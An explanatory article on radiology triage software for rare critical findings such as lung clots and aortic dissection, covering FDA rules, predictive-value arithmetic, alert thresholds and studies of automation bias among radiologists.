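# How clinicians respond to automated prioritisation and alerts for rare critical findings, and when they override them

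## How systems that flag and reorder urgent cases work

Automated prioritisation software reorders a queue of medical cases so that clinicians review the most urgent ones first. Much of its use is in radiology, where a program examines each new scan for a critical finding, such as bleeding in the brain or a blood clot in the lung, and flags the scans in which it suspects one. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets medical images, still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. The software changes the order in which scans come up and what the radiologist expects to find in them.

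Pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, is a good example because several groups have studied software designed to detect it. The clot usually forms in a vein of the leg or pelvis, then travels to the lung and lodges in an artery. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) puts the death rate above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it.

### One scan, two queues

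A patient comes to the emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a clot in the lungs and orders a CT pulmonary angiogram. For this scan, staff inject a dye that makes blood vessels show up white and a clot show up as a dark gap. Hundreds of cross-sectional images go from the scanner to the hospital's image archive, and the scan joins the list of examinations waiting for a radiologist.

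In a first-in, first-out queue, an urgent scan waits behind every examination that arrived before it. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, reconstructed such a queue from 527,234 records at one academic hospital. During working hours, a new examination arrived every 2.2 minutes on average, and a doctor needed a little over six minutes to read one (about twelve for a lung-clot scan), so three radiologists could barely keep up. Before the hospital installed a clot detector, a scan showing a clot took an average of 69 minutes during working hours to go from scanner to first signed report. Radiologists found clots in 15% of the scans ordered to look for them, but in only 0.32% of all the examinations they read, or about one in 313.

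When a detector is added, the archive sends a copy of the scan to a private cloud server, where a neural network analyses it. The network in the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied was trained on more than 15,000 scans annotated by experts. It gives one result for the whole scan, either a suspected clot or none. If the scan is flagged, it moves to the front of the queue, and the radiologist either interrupts the current case to read it or finishes that case first. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place. Flagged scans also move ahead of examinations that the detector was not built to analyse, such as chest X-rays.

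On both routes, the radiologist then opens the full set of images, looks for the dark gap, and writes and signs a report. The time the patient gains depends largely on how busy the department is.

### What reaches the clinician

The software's answer can take four forms, and products often combine them.

Reordering the reading list is the least conspicuous way to prioritise urgent cases, since the clinician simply sees a different case next. Prioritisation gets more complicated when a hospital runs several detectors at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no universal standard for this situation. A department may read all flagged scans in order of arrival, or it may rank the conditions and put a blocked brain artery ahead of a bleed.

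A passive marker labels a case and leaves the reading order to the radiologist. One example is cmTriage, a program for screening mammograms. Its US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) file, reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes an extra column in the worklist that contains either the word "Suspicious" or nothing. Radiologists can sort by that column or ignore it, and the program sends them no message.

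An interruptive alert appears as a pop-up, phone notification or sound while the clinician is busy with something else. The clinician has to respond, even if only by clicking to dismiss it. Doctors were familiar with such alerts long before image analysis because, according to Knowable Magazine, patient-record systems have warned them about dangerous drug interactions for decades.

Risk scores are used more on wards than in radiology. Software in the patient record combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries into a number that estimates the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or of sudden deterioration, and recalculates it as new data come in. The hospital usually sets the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Doctors cannot check a score by looking at a single image, and the patient may not have the condition yet.

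The lung-clot system in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study combines the first three forms. A flagged scan moves to the top of the queue, and a bright orange alert appears in the reading software. The alert comes with a preview of the image slice in which the network detected the clot, with a heat map over the suspicious region. Unflagged scans keep their place and carry a grey marker, so the radiologist opens them already knowing that the software found nothing.

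### Four outcomes

A yes-or-no detector can correctly flag a finding, correctly leave a scan unflagged, raise a false alarm or miss a finding. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial detector's flags with the radiologists' reports on 30,678 lung-clot scans from a 17-facility health system. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published percentages and may be off by a few scans.

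| | Clot reported | No clot reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,846 (true positives) | 237 (false positives) | 3,083 |
| Unflagged | 433 (false negatives) | 27,162 (true negatives) | 27,595 |
| Total | 3,279 | 27,399 | 30,678 |

Five measures come out of this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain the finding: 3,279 of 30,678, or 10.7%.
- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the software flags: 2,846 of 3,279, or 86.8%.
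- Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that it leaves unflagged: 27,162 of 27,399, or 99.1%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that contain the finding: 2,846 of 3,083, or 92.3%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that do not contain it: 27,162 of 27,595, or 98.4%.

Manufacturers advertise sensitivity and specificity, which measure how often the software is right given the patient's true condition. A radiologist with a new scan knows only whether the software flagged it, so she needs the predictive values. Here, about one flag in 13 is wrong, and about one unflagged scan in 64 contains a clot. Both figures change with prevalence, even when the software stays the same.

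The detector is probably slightly less accurate than the table suggests. Mansuri and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the scans because the radiology reports described the images as inadequate or the diagnosis as uncertain, and these were presumably the hard ones. Nobody independently checked the images, either. A language model extracted each diagnosis from the report, which was written by a radiologist who had seen the software's output. A clot that both the software and the radiologist missed therefore counts as a true negative.

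Clinicians can respond to this kind of output in two ways, known as compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on a flag, for example by opening the scan at once, examining the coloured region closely or phoning the ward. Reliance means relaxing when there is no flag, which might involve reading a grey-marked scan faster, later or with less suspicion. A radiologist may show a lot of one and little of the other. Reliance is much harder to observe than compliance, which leaves a record because the report either confirms or rejects the flag. Radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data agreed with 84% of flags and 97% of all-clears, but someone who ignored the software completely would also agree with nearly every all-clear, because nearly every unflagged scan is free of clots.

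### What the software may claim in the United States

The FDA classifies these products separately as radiological computer-aided triage and notification software. According to FDA's *Product Classification*, such a device identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for clinicians named in advance, and provides no information from its image analysis "other than triage and notification". It may alert a radiologist to a scan that should be looked at soon, but may not claim to diagnose anything.

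The regulation also says that the device must not remove cases from a reading queue, and must not mark or direct attention to a specific place in the original image. A heat map over a preview picture leaves the original image unmarked, but it still seems to direct attention. The device runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every case. The labelling of cmTriage therefore states that radiologists are responsible for reviewing each examination and should not rely on the program to make or confirm a diagnosis.

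Products in this class are rated as moderate risk (class II) and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer has to report how accurate the software is by itself and show that it provides effective triage, for instance through faster review of flagged images. The requirements for the class do not explicitly include a test of how well radiologists diagnose when they can see the flags. CureMetrix tested its product cmTriage on 1,255 stored mammograms, 400 of them with cancer, and reported that the software alone had a sensitivity of 86.9%, a specificity of 88.5% and an average processing time of 3.35 minutes.

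Counts of these devices vary with the method. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, wrote in November 2025 that the agency had cleared more than 87. More recent copies of the FDA's records give a higher total across the class's two product codes. Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software* lists 85 clearances up to May 2026, and its *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* lists 39, the latest from December 2025. These 124 clearances cover fewer distinct products, because a manufacturer often gets a new clearance for a revised or extended version. Aidoc holds 30 of the clearances, many under the same trade name.

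### Why the errors are supposed to be harmless

The argument for this arrangement is that human review makes the software's errors harmless. If the software flagged a healthy patient's scan, the radiologist would find no clot and lose a few minutes. A scan with a missed clot would keep its place in the queue, and the radiologist would find the clot at the same point as without the software.

The argument needs four premises:

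1. A clinician reviews every case.
2. The review comes in time to help the patient.
3. The clinician gives the case undiminished attention, as much as if the software did not exist.
4. The clinician's errors are independent of the software's.

Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt triage software and several related device types from premarket review under certain conditions, arguing in part that radiologists readily detect changes in such devices by looking at the images. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency refused in April 2026. It objected that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader's and the software's findings match the true state of disease until a misdiagnosis has already happened. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed human oversight makes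 people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

The regulation directly supports only the first premise. It sets no deadline for unflagged scans, and every scan that moves up the queue pushes others down. Labelling also cannot guarantee attention, which depends on psychology.

If the other three conditions hold, so that a clinician reviews every case in time and with full attention, patients should be no worse off than before the software arrived, even if it and the clinician find the same cases difficult. If their errors are also independent, the clinician will catch the software's misses at the usual rate. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz makes a more modest claim in Knowable Magazine, that radiologists will find some of what a machine misses because the two kinds of intelligence differ. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026)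 likewise says that human and software errors "only partially overlap", with human errors coming from fatigue, distraction and failures of perception, and software errors from unfamiliar data or missing context. But errors that only partially overlap are not independent if both tend to miss the same kinds of case. Mansuri and colleagues found that their detector missed a larger share of clots in smaller arteries, from under 1% of those straddling the main fork to 27% of those in the smallest branches, and human readers also tend to miss the small ones.

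The 433 false negatives in the table include only patients whose clot was missed by the software but reported by a radiologist. If radiologists miss one in ten of the clots that the software misses, about 48 more patients had a clot that both missed. If they miss four in ten, that number rises to about 289.

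## Why most alerts for a rare finding are false

In an aortic dissection, the inner layer of the body's main artery tears and blood pushes between the layers of the artery wall. It kills 1–2% of patients per hour over the first two days, according to *Real-World Validation of a Deep Learning AI-Based Detection Algorithm*, so it is an obvious target for software that moves urgent scans forward. It is also rare, even among patients who have a CT scan that could show it.

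Larson, Poff and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Value of Radiology Artificial Intelligence Applications*, tested Aidoc's dissection detector on scans from a large radiology practice. Hall (2026), in *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology*, reports that it had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 98.9%. Only 21.1% of its flags were correct, compared with 92% for the almost equally accurate clot detector that Mansuri and colleagues studied. Nearly all of that gap comes from prevalence, because about 11% of the lung scans contained a clot, while only 0.3% of the scans in the dissection study contained a dissection.

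### Ten thousand scans

Suppose the detector analyses 10,000 scans. At a prevalence of 0.3%, 30 of them contain a dissection, and the detector flags about 26 of these. It also wrongly flags 1.1% of the other 9,970 scans, or about 110. A radiologist therefore receives about 136 flags, of which about 26 are correct, so the PPV is about 19%.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given the disease into the chance of the disease given a flag:

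PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

The published PPV is 21.1% rather than 19% because the published prevalence is rounded. Any prevalence between 0.25% and 0.35% rounds to 0.3%, and across that range the PPV rises from about 16% to 21%. A true prevalence of 0.34% would produce the published PPV.

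The table repeats the calculation for two higher prevalences, assuming sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The highest, 15%, is the share of scans for lung clots that showed a clot at the hospital Thompson and colleagues studied.

| Prevalence | Dissections in 10,000 scans | Correct flags | Missed | False flags | PPV | Unflagged scans per missed dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 26 | 4 | 110 | 19% | 2,250 |
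| 3% | 300 | 256 | 44 | 107 | 71% | 220 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 1,281 | 219 | 94 | 93% | 39 |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because most scans in all three are free of dissection, but the number of correct flags does change.

Most of the detector's flags are false when the prevalence of dissection is below about 1.3%. Dividing its sensitivity (85.4%) by its false-positive rate (1.1%) gives a likelihood ratio of about 78, so a flag multiplies the odds of a dissection by 78. At prevalences below 1.3%, the odds start below 1 to 78 and are still less than 1 to 1 after a flag. A radiologist who judged every flag correctly would then override more than half of them.

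Better sensitivity would barely raise the PPV. A detector that caught all 30 dissections but still raised 110 false flags would have a PPV of about 21%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would need to raise only 26 false flags in 10,000 scans, which means a specificity of 99.74% rather than 98.9%. That improvement looks small but is hard to achieve.

Rarity raises the NPV. Only about one in 2,250 unflagged scans contains a dissection, so the NPV is 99.96%, but a program that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 99.7% on the same scans. It is more informative to compare the risk with what it was before the software ran, one in 333. The absence of a flag lowers the risk nearly sevenfold, which is useful but much less impressive than 99.96% sounds. Rarity also raises the NPV of human readers in breast screening. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that radiologists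 in a study of 26,693 digital mammograms detected 88.6% of cancers, so they missed more than one in ten, and their NPV was still 99.9%.

A high NPV also means that radiologists rarely see the software miss anything. A radiologist who reads 20 of these scans a day would come across an unflagged dissection about once every five months of working days, assuming she recognised it. She therefore has little chance to learn from experience how far she can trust an unflagged scan.

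### Why test sets make the flags look better

Developers usually test detectors on sets with a much higher proportion of positive cases than a hospital would see. At a prevalence of 0.3%, a random sample would need about 67,000 scans to include 200 dissections, and experts would have to review every scan to establish the correct answers. Enriching the set with positive cases makes it practical to measure sensitivity, but a PPV calculated on that set will not hold in a hospital, where prevalence is lower.

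The viz.ai-style claim of a high PPV is easy to check with Bayes' rule.

*Real-World Validation of a Deep Learning AI-Based Detection Algorithm* reported that Viz Aortic Dissection had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 97.3% on 1,303 CT angiograms. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, was 80.1%, but 10.5% of the scans contained a dissection. Prevalence can be that high because positive cases were added, or because the sample included only angiograms, which doctors tend to order when they already suspect a damaged vessel. At a prevalence of 0.3%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 9.5%.

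Aidoc's own test for the FDA used a more heavily enriched set of 509 scans from five US sites, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. FDA (2025) reports 92.7% sensitivity and 92.8% specificity. Those results are consistent with about 205 dissections, or 40% of the scans, in which case about nine flags in ten would have been correct. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2025) instead gives a PPV of 24.7%, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 2.5%, so Aidoc presumably recalculated the PPV for a more realistic population. Even 2.5% is about eight times the prevalence that Larson and colleagues found. At a prevalence of 0.3%, the PPV would be under 4%.

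The program in another Aidoc file has slightly lower sensitivity (87.8%) and specificity (91.6%), yet Innolitics lists its PPV as 47.6%, which fits a prevalence of about 8%. Its PPV is nearly twice that of the more accurate program only because it was calculated for a population in which the finding is more common.

In 2019, the teleradiology company Virtual Radiologic tested a detector for aortic dissection and rupture on 118 scan series, of which 68 were positive. For dissection, it had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The company then ran it for four weeks on about 35,000 scans. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI model classifies aortic dissection, rupture on CT*, the program moved 1,901 scans forward, and 105 of them showed a dissection or rupture. That is a PPV of about 5.5%, or about 17 false flags for every correct one, even though the team had deliberately favoured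 specificity to limit the number of flags.

Enrichment can also change sensitivity and specificity, and correcting a PPV for prevalence does not fix this. Sensitivity will look too high if developers pick obvious dissections, and specificity will look too low if they pick healthy scans that resemble dissections. The specificity of Aidoc's software was 92.8% in the FDA file and 98.9% in Larson and colleagues' study, so the false-flag rate was more than six times higher in the FDA file. The choice of scans is one possible explanation, but the two tests may also have used different software versions or settings. A hospital still has to measure the false-flag rate on its own patients.

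### Thirteen detectors in one practice

Larson and colleagues tried to do this at scale. Between July 2022 and November 2024, they evaluated 13 Aidoc models for 12 clinical tasks on 88,645 examinations, before the practice put the models into use. They compared the software's results with the radiologists' clinical reports. The software generally had higher sensitivity but lower PPV than the radiologists.

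*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three programs on chest X-rays from health screening, where lung cancer is rare. The programs produced between 0.065 and 0.147 false positives per examination, while the human first readers produced 0.002. The program with the fewest false positives produced one in about 15 examinations, compared with one in 500 for the readers.

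Larson and colleagues wanted to know more than whether a detector was accurate. An accurate detector can add nothing if radiologists already find the same cases. Poff, one of Larson's co-authors, who directs clinical AI at the company Radiology Partners, describes in Health Imaging's *5 steps for evaluating radiology AI applications* a program that could identify collapsed lungs but added no value because the radiologists were already identifying them.

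The study therefore measured an enhanced detection rate, which counts the positive cases that the software detected and the radiologist missed. The absolute rate, measured against all examinations, ranged from 0.03% to 2.28% across tasks. At the lowest rate, the software would add about three findings per 10,000 examinations. The relative rate, measured against positive cases, ranged from 4.5% to 60.5%.

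These gains are only potential, because the calculation assumes that radiologists accept every correct flag and ignore every wrong one, as Kottler points out in *Proving Value with Qualitative and Quantitative Metrics*. In her examples from Radiology Partners, for brain bleeds and lung clots, much of the promised benefit did not appear once the models were in use. The assumption is close to the claim that human review makes errors harmless. It failed here because some correct flags evidently did not change the diagnosis.

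The researchers used a gain-to-pain ratio, which Hall defines as a measure of the tradeoff between enhanced detection and increased false positives. Hall gives a ratio of .03 for the dissection detector, which matches, after rounding, an enhanced detection rate of 0.03% divided by a false-flag rate of 1.1%. If the ratio is calculated this way, the detector offered roughly one extra dissection for every 37 false flags. Larson told Hall that the ratio is "a metric of trust", because radiologists will neither like nor trust a model that produces many false positives.

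The researchers also asked how much help radiologists wanted with each task. A workgroup of four radiologists rated the tasks by how tedious they were, how likely a radiologist was to miss the finding and how much harm a miss could do. They rated five tasks as having high inherent value, five as medium and two as low. After adding the performance data, they predicted high overall value for five models, medium for five and low for three.

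Once the models were in use, the practice surveyed its radiologists, and their opinions matched the predictions for ten of the 12 tasks. However, only 54 of 125 radiologists replied, and the survey measured whether they found a model valuable, not whether patients did better.

Poff suggests that smaller practices can learn a lot from 10 to 20 real cases, especially those where the software and the radiologist disagree. That seems reasonable for a common finding. For dissection, however, nearly all disagreements would be false flags, and 20 of them would include, on average, fewer than one dissection that the software had missed. Such a check would quickly show if a detector raises too many false flags, but could easily fail to show that it misses too many dissections.

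### Several detectors on one scan

Even at a rate of 1.1%, false flags can add up, because hospitals can run many detectors on the same scan. In March 2026, the FDA cleared a single Aidoc device that checks a CT scan for a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder (FDA, 2026). It raises a separate flag for each suspected finding.

Suppose ten detectors, each with a specificity of 98.9%, analyse a scan with none of the ten findings. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them flags the scan is 0.989¹⁰, or 89.5%, so about 10.5% of such scans would get at least one false flag. With four detectors, the figure would be 4.3%. With ten detectors at the 92.8% specificity in Aidoc's FDA file, it would be 53%, and a flag would no longer separate urgent scans from the rest.

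The detectors' errors are probably not fully independent. Patient movement during a scan may cause errors in several detectors at once, and the four modules in the new Aidoc device share an underlying model. Overlapping errors would concentrate the false flags on fewer scans without reducing their number. Ten detectors, each with a specificity of 98.9%, produce about 1,100 false flags per 10,000 normal scans. Those flags would fall on about 1,050 scans if the errors were independent, and on 110 scans, with ten flags each, if all ten detectors always made errors on the same scans.

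Adding detectors for equally rare findings does not lower any one detector's PPV, so about one flag in five would still be correct. But a radiologist who reads 100 scans would see about 11 false flags instead of about one, and clinicians tend to respond less as false alerts increase. Manufacturers and regulators assess each detector's accuracy separately, so acceptable results for every product do not show that the total number of false flags is acceptable.

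### Where to set the threshold

A detector's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the cutoff chosen for it. The network typically gives each scan a score, and the software flags scans that score above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more dissections but also produces more false flags. According to the FDA, Aidoc's dissection software has four operating points besides the default, each with a different balance between sensitivity and specificity.

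The best cutoff depends on what the errors cost. Let M be the cost of leaving a dissection unflagged, F the cost of a false flag, and p the probability that a particular scan contains a dissection. Leaving the scan unflagged has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is the better choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag, the software should flag every scan with more than about a 1% chance of showing the finding. It then makes sense to accept many false flags for each correct one, so a low PPV does not prove that the cutoff is wrong.

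To see where prevalence comes in, it helps to separate what the image shows from how common the disease is. Let L be the likelihood ratio for a particular score, meaning how many times more common that score is among scans with a dissection than among scans without one. The same rule then becomes

L > ((1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence) × (F ÷ M)

If M is still 100 times F, the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 3.3 at a prevalence of 0.3% and about 0.06 at a prevalence of 15%. At the higher prevalence, the software should flag even scans that look fairly reassuring. A manufacturer that sets one cutoff for every hospital is therefore assuming a prevalence, a ratio of M to F, or both.

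When a finding is rare, trading specificity for sensitivity adds many false flags for each extra case caught. Suppose the two published results for Aidoc's dissection software were two settings of one program. At a prevalence of 0.3%, moving from 85.4% sensitivity and 98.9% specificity to 92.7% sensitivity and 92.8% specificity would catch about two more dissections in 10,000 scans and add about 608 false flags, or roughly 280 per extra dissection. At a prevalence of 15%, the same move would add fewer than five false flags per extra dissection.

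M and F are hard to quantify when a radiologist reads every scan anyway. M is the harm from a delayed diagnosis if she would find the dissection without a flag, and the harm from a missed diagnosis if she would not. The harm from delay depends on how long the queue is and how quickly the patient is deteriorating. F includes the interruption and the extra wait for patients whose scans the flagged one moves ahead of.

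Anyone who argues that human review makes errors harmless is treating F as close to zero. If F were zero, the formula would give a cutoff of zero and the software should flag every scan, which would leave the queue in its original order.

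## Automation bias: accepting a wrong alert or a wrong all-clear

Automation bias means relying on a system's output in place of one's own examination, and so repeating its errors. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a radiologist follows a wrong flag, such as by reporting an aortic dissection where the heartbeat has only blurred the vessel wall. In an omission error, she misses a real dissection because the software did not flag it. Either mistake undermines the assumption that she reads each scan as well as she would without the software.

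### Telling bias from agreement

A clinician who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not prove automation bias. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their assisted diagnosis matched an error by the software 93 times, but they had also been wrong without it 81 of those times and had changed from a right answer to a wrong one only 12 times.

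In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted only cases where an expert abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved the estimates overall, but the experts switched from a correct judgement to wrong advice about 7% of the time. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

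Automation bias overlaps with anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a particular piece of information, usually the first one received. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving about halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. In their experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate. They call this anchoring, but it looks close to reasonable, since moving halfway gives both estimates equal influence.

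AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in Milan that measured the two biases separately. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the investigators secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggested ratings by one category. Radiologists who saw the suggestion before deciding followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after a first reading, they revised a correct rating towards the wrong one in 33.9%, so forming an opinion first gave these readers little protection.

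Complacency means checking a system less because it seems dependable. It is a state of attention, so a radiologist can be complacent for months without making an error if the scans she skims are normal. Complacency also depends on how much work checking takes. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewing AI-suggested annotations were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

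Finally, a clinician may change her behaviour because the output is good evidence. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This shift in attention could reflect complacency or a better use of the same few seconds.

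### When relaxing is reasonable

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) treats automation bias as a threat to human oversight, which the EU AI Act requires for diagnostic AI, and to the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". But a radiologist who signs every report still makes the final decision, even if she mostly goes along with the software. To show that her deference is an error, a critic has to establish that:

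- working alone, she would have been right in some of the cases that the software gets wrong
- the output changes her judgement in those cases
- she gives the output more weight than its accuracy warrants
- a full independent examination of every case is worth the time it takes.

The claim about time is the hardest to defend when a finding is rare. In the dissection example, 99.96% of unflagged scans contained no dissection. Suppose a radiologist working without software finds 90% of dissections, so she misses three of the 30 in 10,000 scans. With software, she confirms all 26 flagged dissections but looks less carefully at the aorta in unflagged scans and finds only two of the remaining four, so she misses two dissections instead of three. If she also spends a minute less on each unflagged scan, she saves about 164 hours.

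If the radiologist had kept to her old standard on the unflagged scans, she would have missed 0.4 dissections on average instead of two. Each extra dissection found would have taken about 100 hours of reading. A department short of radiologists could plausibly do more good with those hours elsewhere, so relaxing the standard is not irrational in itself.

A radiologist can reasonably relax after an all-clear, but only within limits. The nearly sevenfold drop in risk justifies relaxing, not the 99.96% figure. The all-clear also covers only the aorta, not a tumour or a fracture on the same scan. And she needs a rough idea of how often the software misses a dissection, which she is unlikely to learn from her own experience.

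The software's errors can harm patients even when the radiologist respects these limits. In the example, she has a 50% chance of missing a dissection that the software didn't flag, compared with 10% without the software. The software makes that patient worse off, although it benefits patients as a group.

### Wrong flags and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology dates from 2023. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

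*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the automated suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These gaps measure the difference between reading with wrong suggestions and reading with right ones, so part of each gap may be the benefit of right suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones. A comparison with unaided clinicians found a smaller effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians correctly diagnosed 63% of a set of cases when working alone, and 53% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions for them.

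Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested a situation closer to a false alarm for a rare finding. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery, and about 2% of people have one. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without a commercial detector. In ten scans, the detector had wrongly marked at least one normal vessel, typically a loop or a harmless widening where a branch begins.

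The three least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 such spots as certainly normal without the marks, but only seven with them, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. These readers also benefited most from the detector, finding 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%.

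Two radiologists told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. If a radiologist ordered an unnecessary scan for this reason, her decision would look like automation bias from the report alone, even though she didn't believe the software.

Kim and colleagues did not deliberately include scans in which the detector had missed an aneurysm, so they could not test for omission errors. The readers in the study did not seem worried about these errors, and many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product for high sensitivity.

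### Missed findings

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested for omission errors in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed the cancer in 14, wrongly marked a healthy breast in 14, correctly marked a cancer in 26 and correctly left six unmarked.

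On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with AI. The mammograms were the same in both conditions, so the images do not explain the drop.

On the missed cancers, readers also made about 6% fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI than without it (0.44 compared with 0.47), while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Less searching is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

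On the 14 healthy cases with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this to mean that radiologists handled false marks well. But at 39% specificity, a typical reader still wrongly recalled eight or nine of the 14 women. These cases looked suspicious to people as well as to the software.

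The way the software presented its marks might explain the improvement. It scored each mark from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A mark scored 10 may have reassured them, whereas a plain flag would have alarmed them.

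The order of the readings could also explain these results. Every reader did the unaided round first. If they had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity risen, which is what happened. However, Hall quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only when the software was wrong, and a general shift between rounds would not obviously produce that pattern.

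There is still good reason to expect wrong all-clears to do more damage than wrong flags, because a flag gives the radiologist a place to check. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which tested brain-bleed detectors on 3,902 emergency scans, describes the false positives as often easy for human readers to dismiss. To check an all-clear, the radiologist has to search the entire scan, which the software seems to have done already.

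Not all the evidence shows this asymmetry. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with 70% of the software's misses and 76% of its false positives. The paper also says that they rejected 30% of the false positives, so either the 76% or the 30% figure must be slightly off. These percentages do not separate readers who changed their minds from readers who would have made the same mistake alone. Overall, AI assistance greatly improved the readers' accuracy.

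### Would an attentive reader have caught the miss?

Data from breast screening suggest that software misses some cancers radiologists can detect, so a radiologist who pays less attention after an all-clear may miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined 85,220 mammograms that an AI system would have ruled out as normal. In 223 of these cases the woman had cancer, and radiologists in ordinary practice had recalled 141 of those women (63%).

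In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, radiologists reviewed cancers that either the AI or human readers had missed. They gave the AI's misses an average probability of malignancy of 25.8%, compared with 33.8% for the human misses, and described only 17% of the AI's misses as very visible. So a fully attentive reader would catch many of the AI's misses but far from all, presumably because the rest are hard to see.

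Clinicians sometimes resist the software when it is wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions when most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of them, and 52 of those 76 AI errors were misses. The count covers only disagreements, so it does not show how often the radiologists wrongly agreed with the software.

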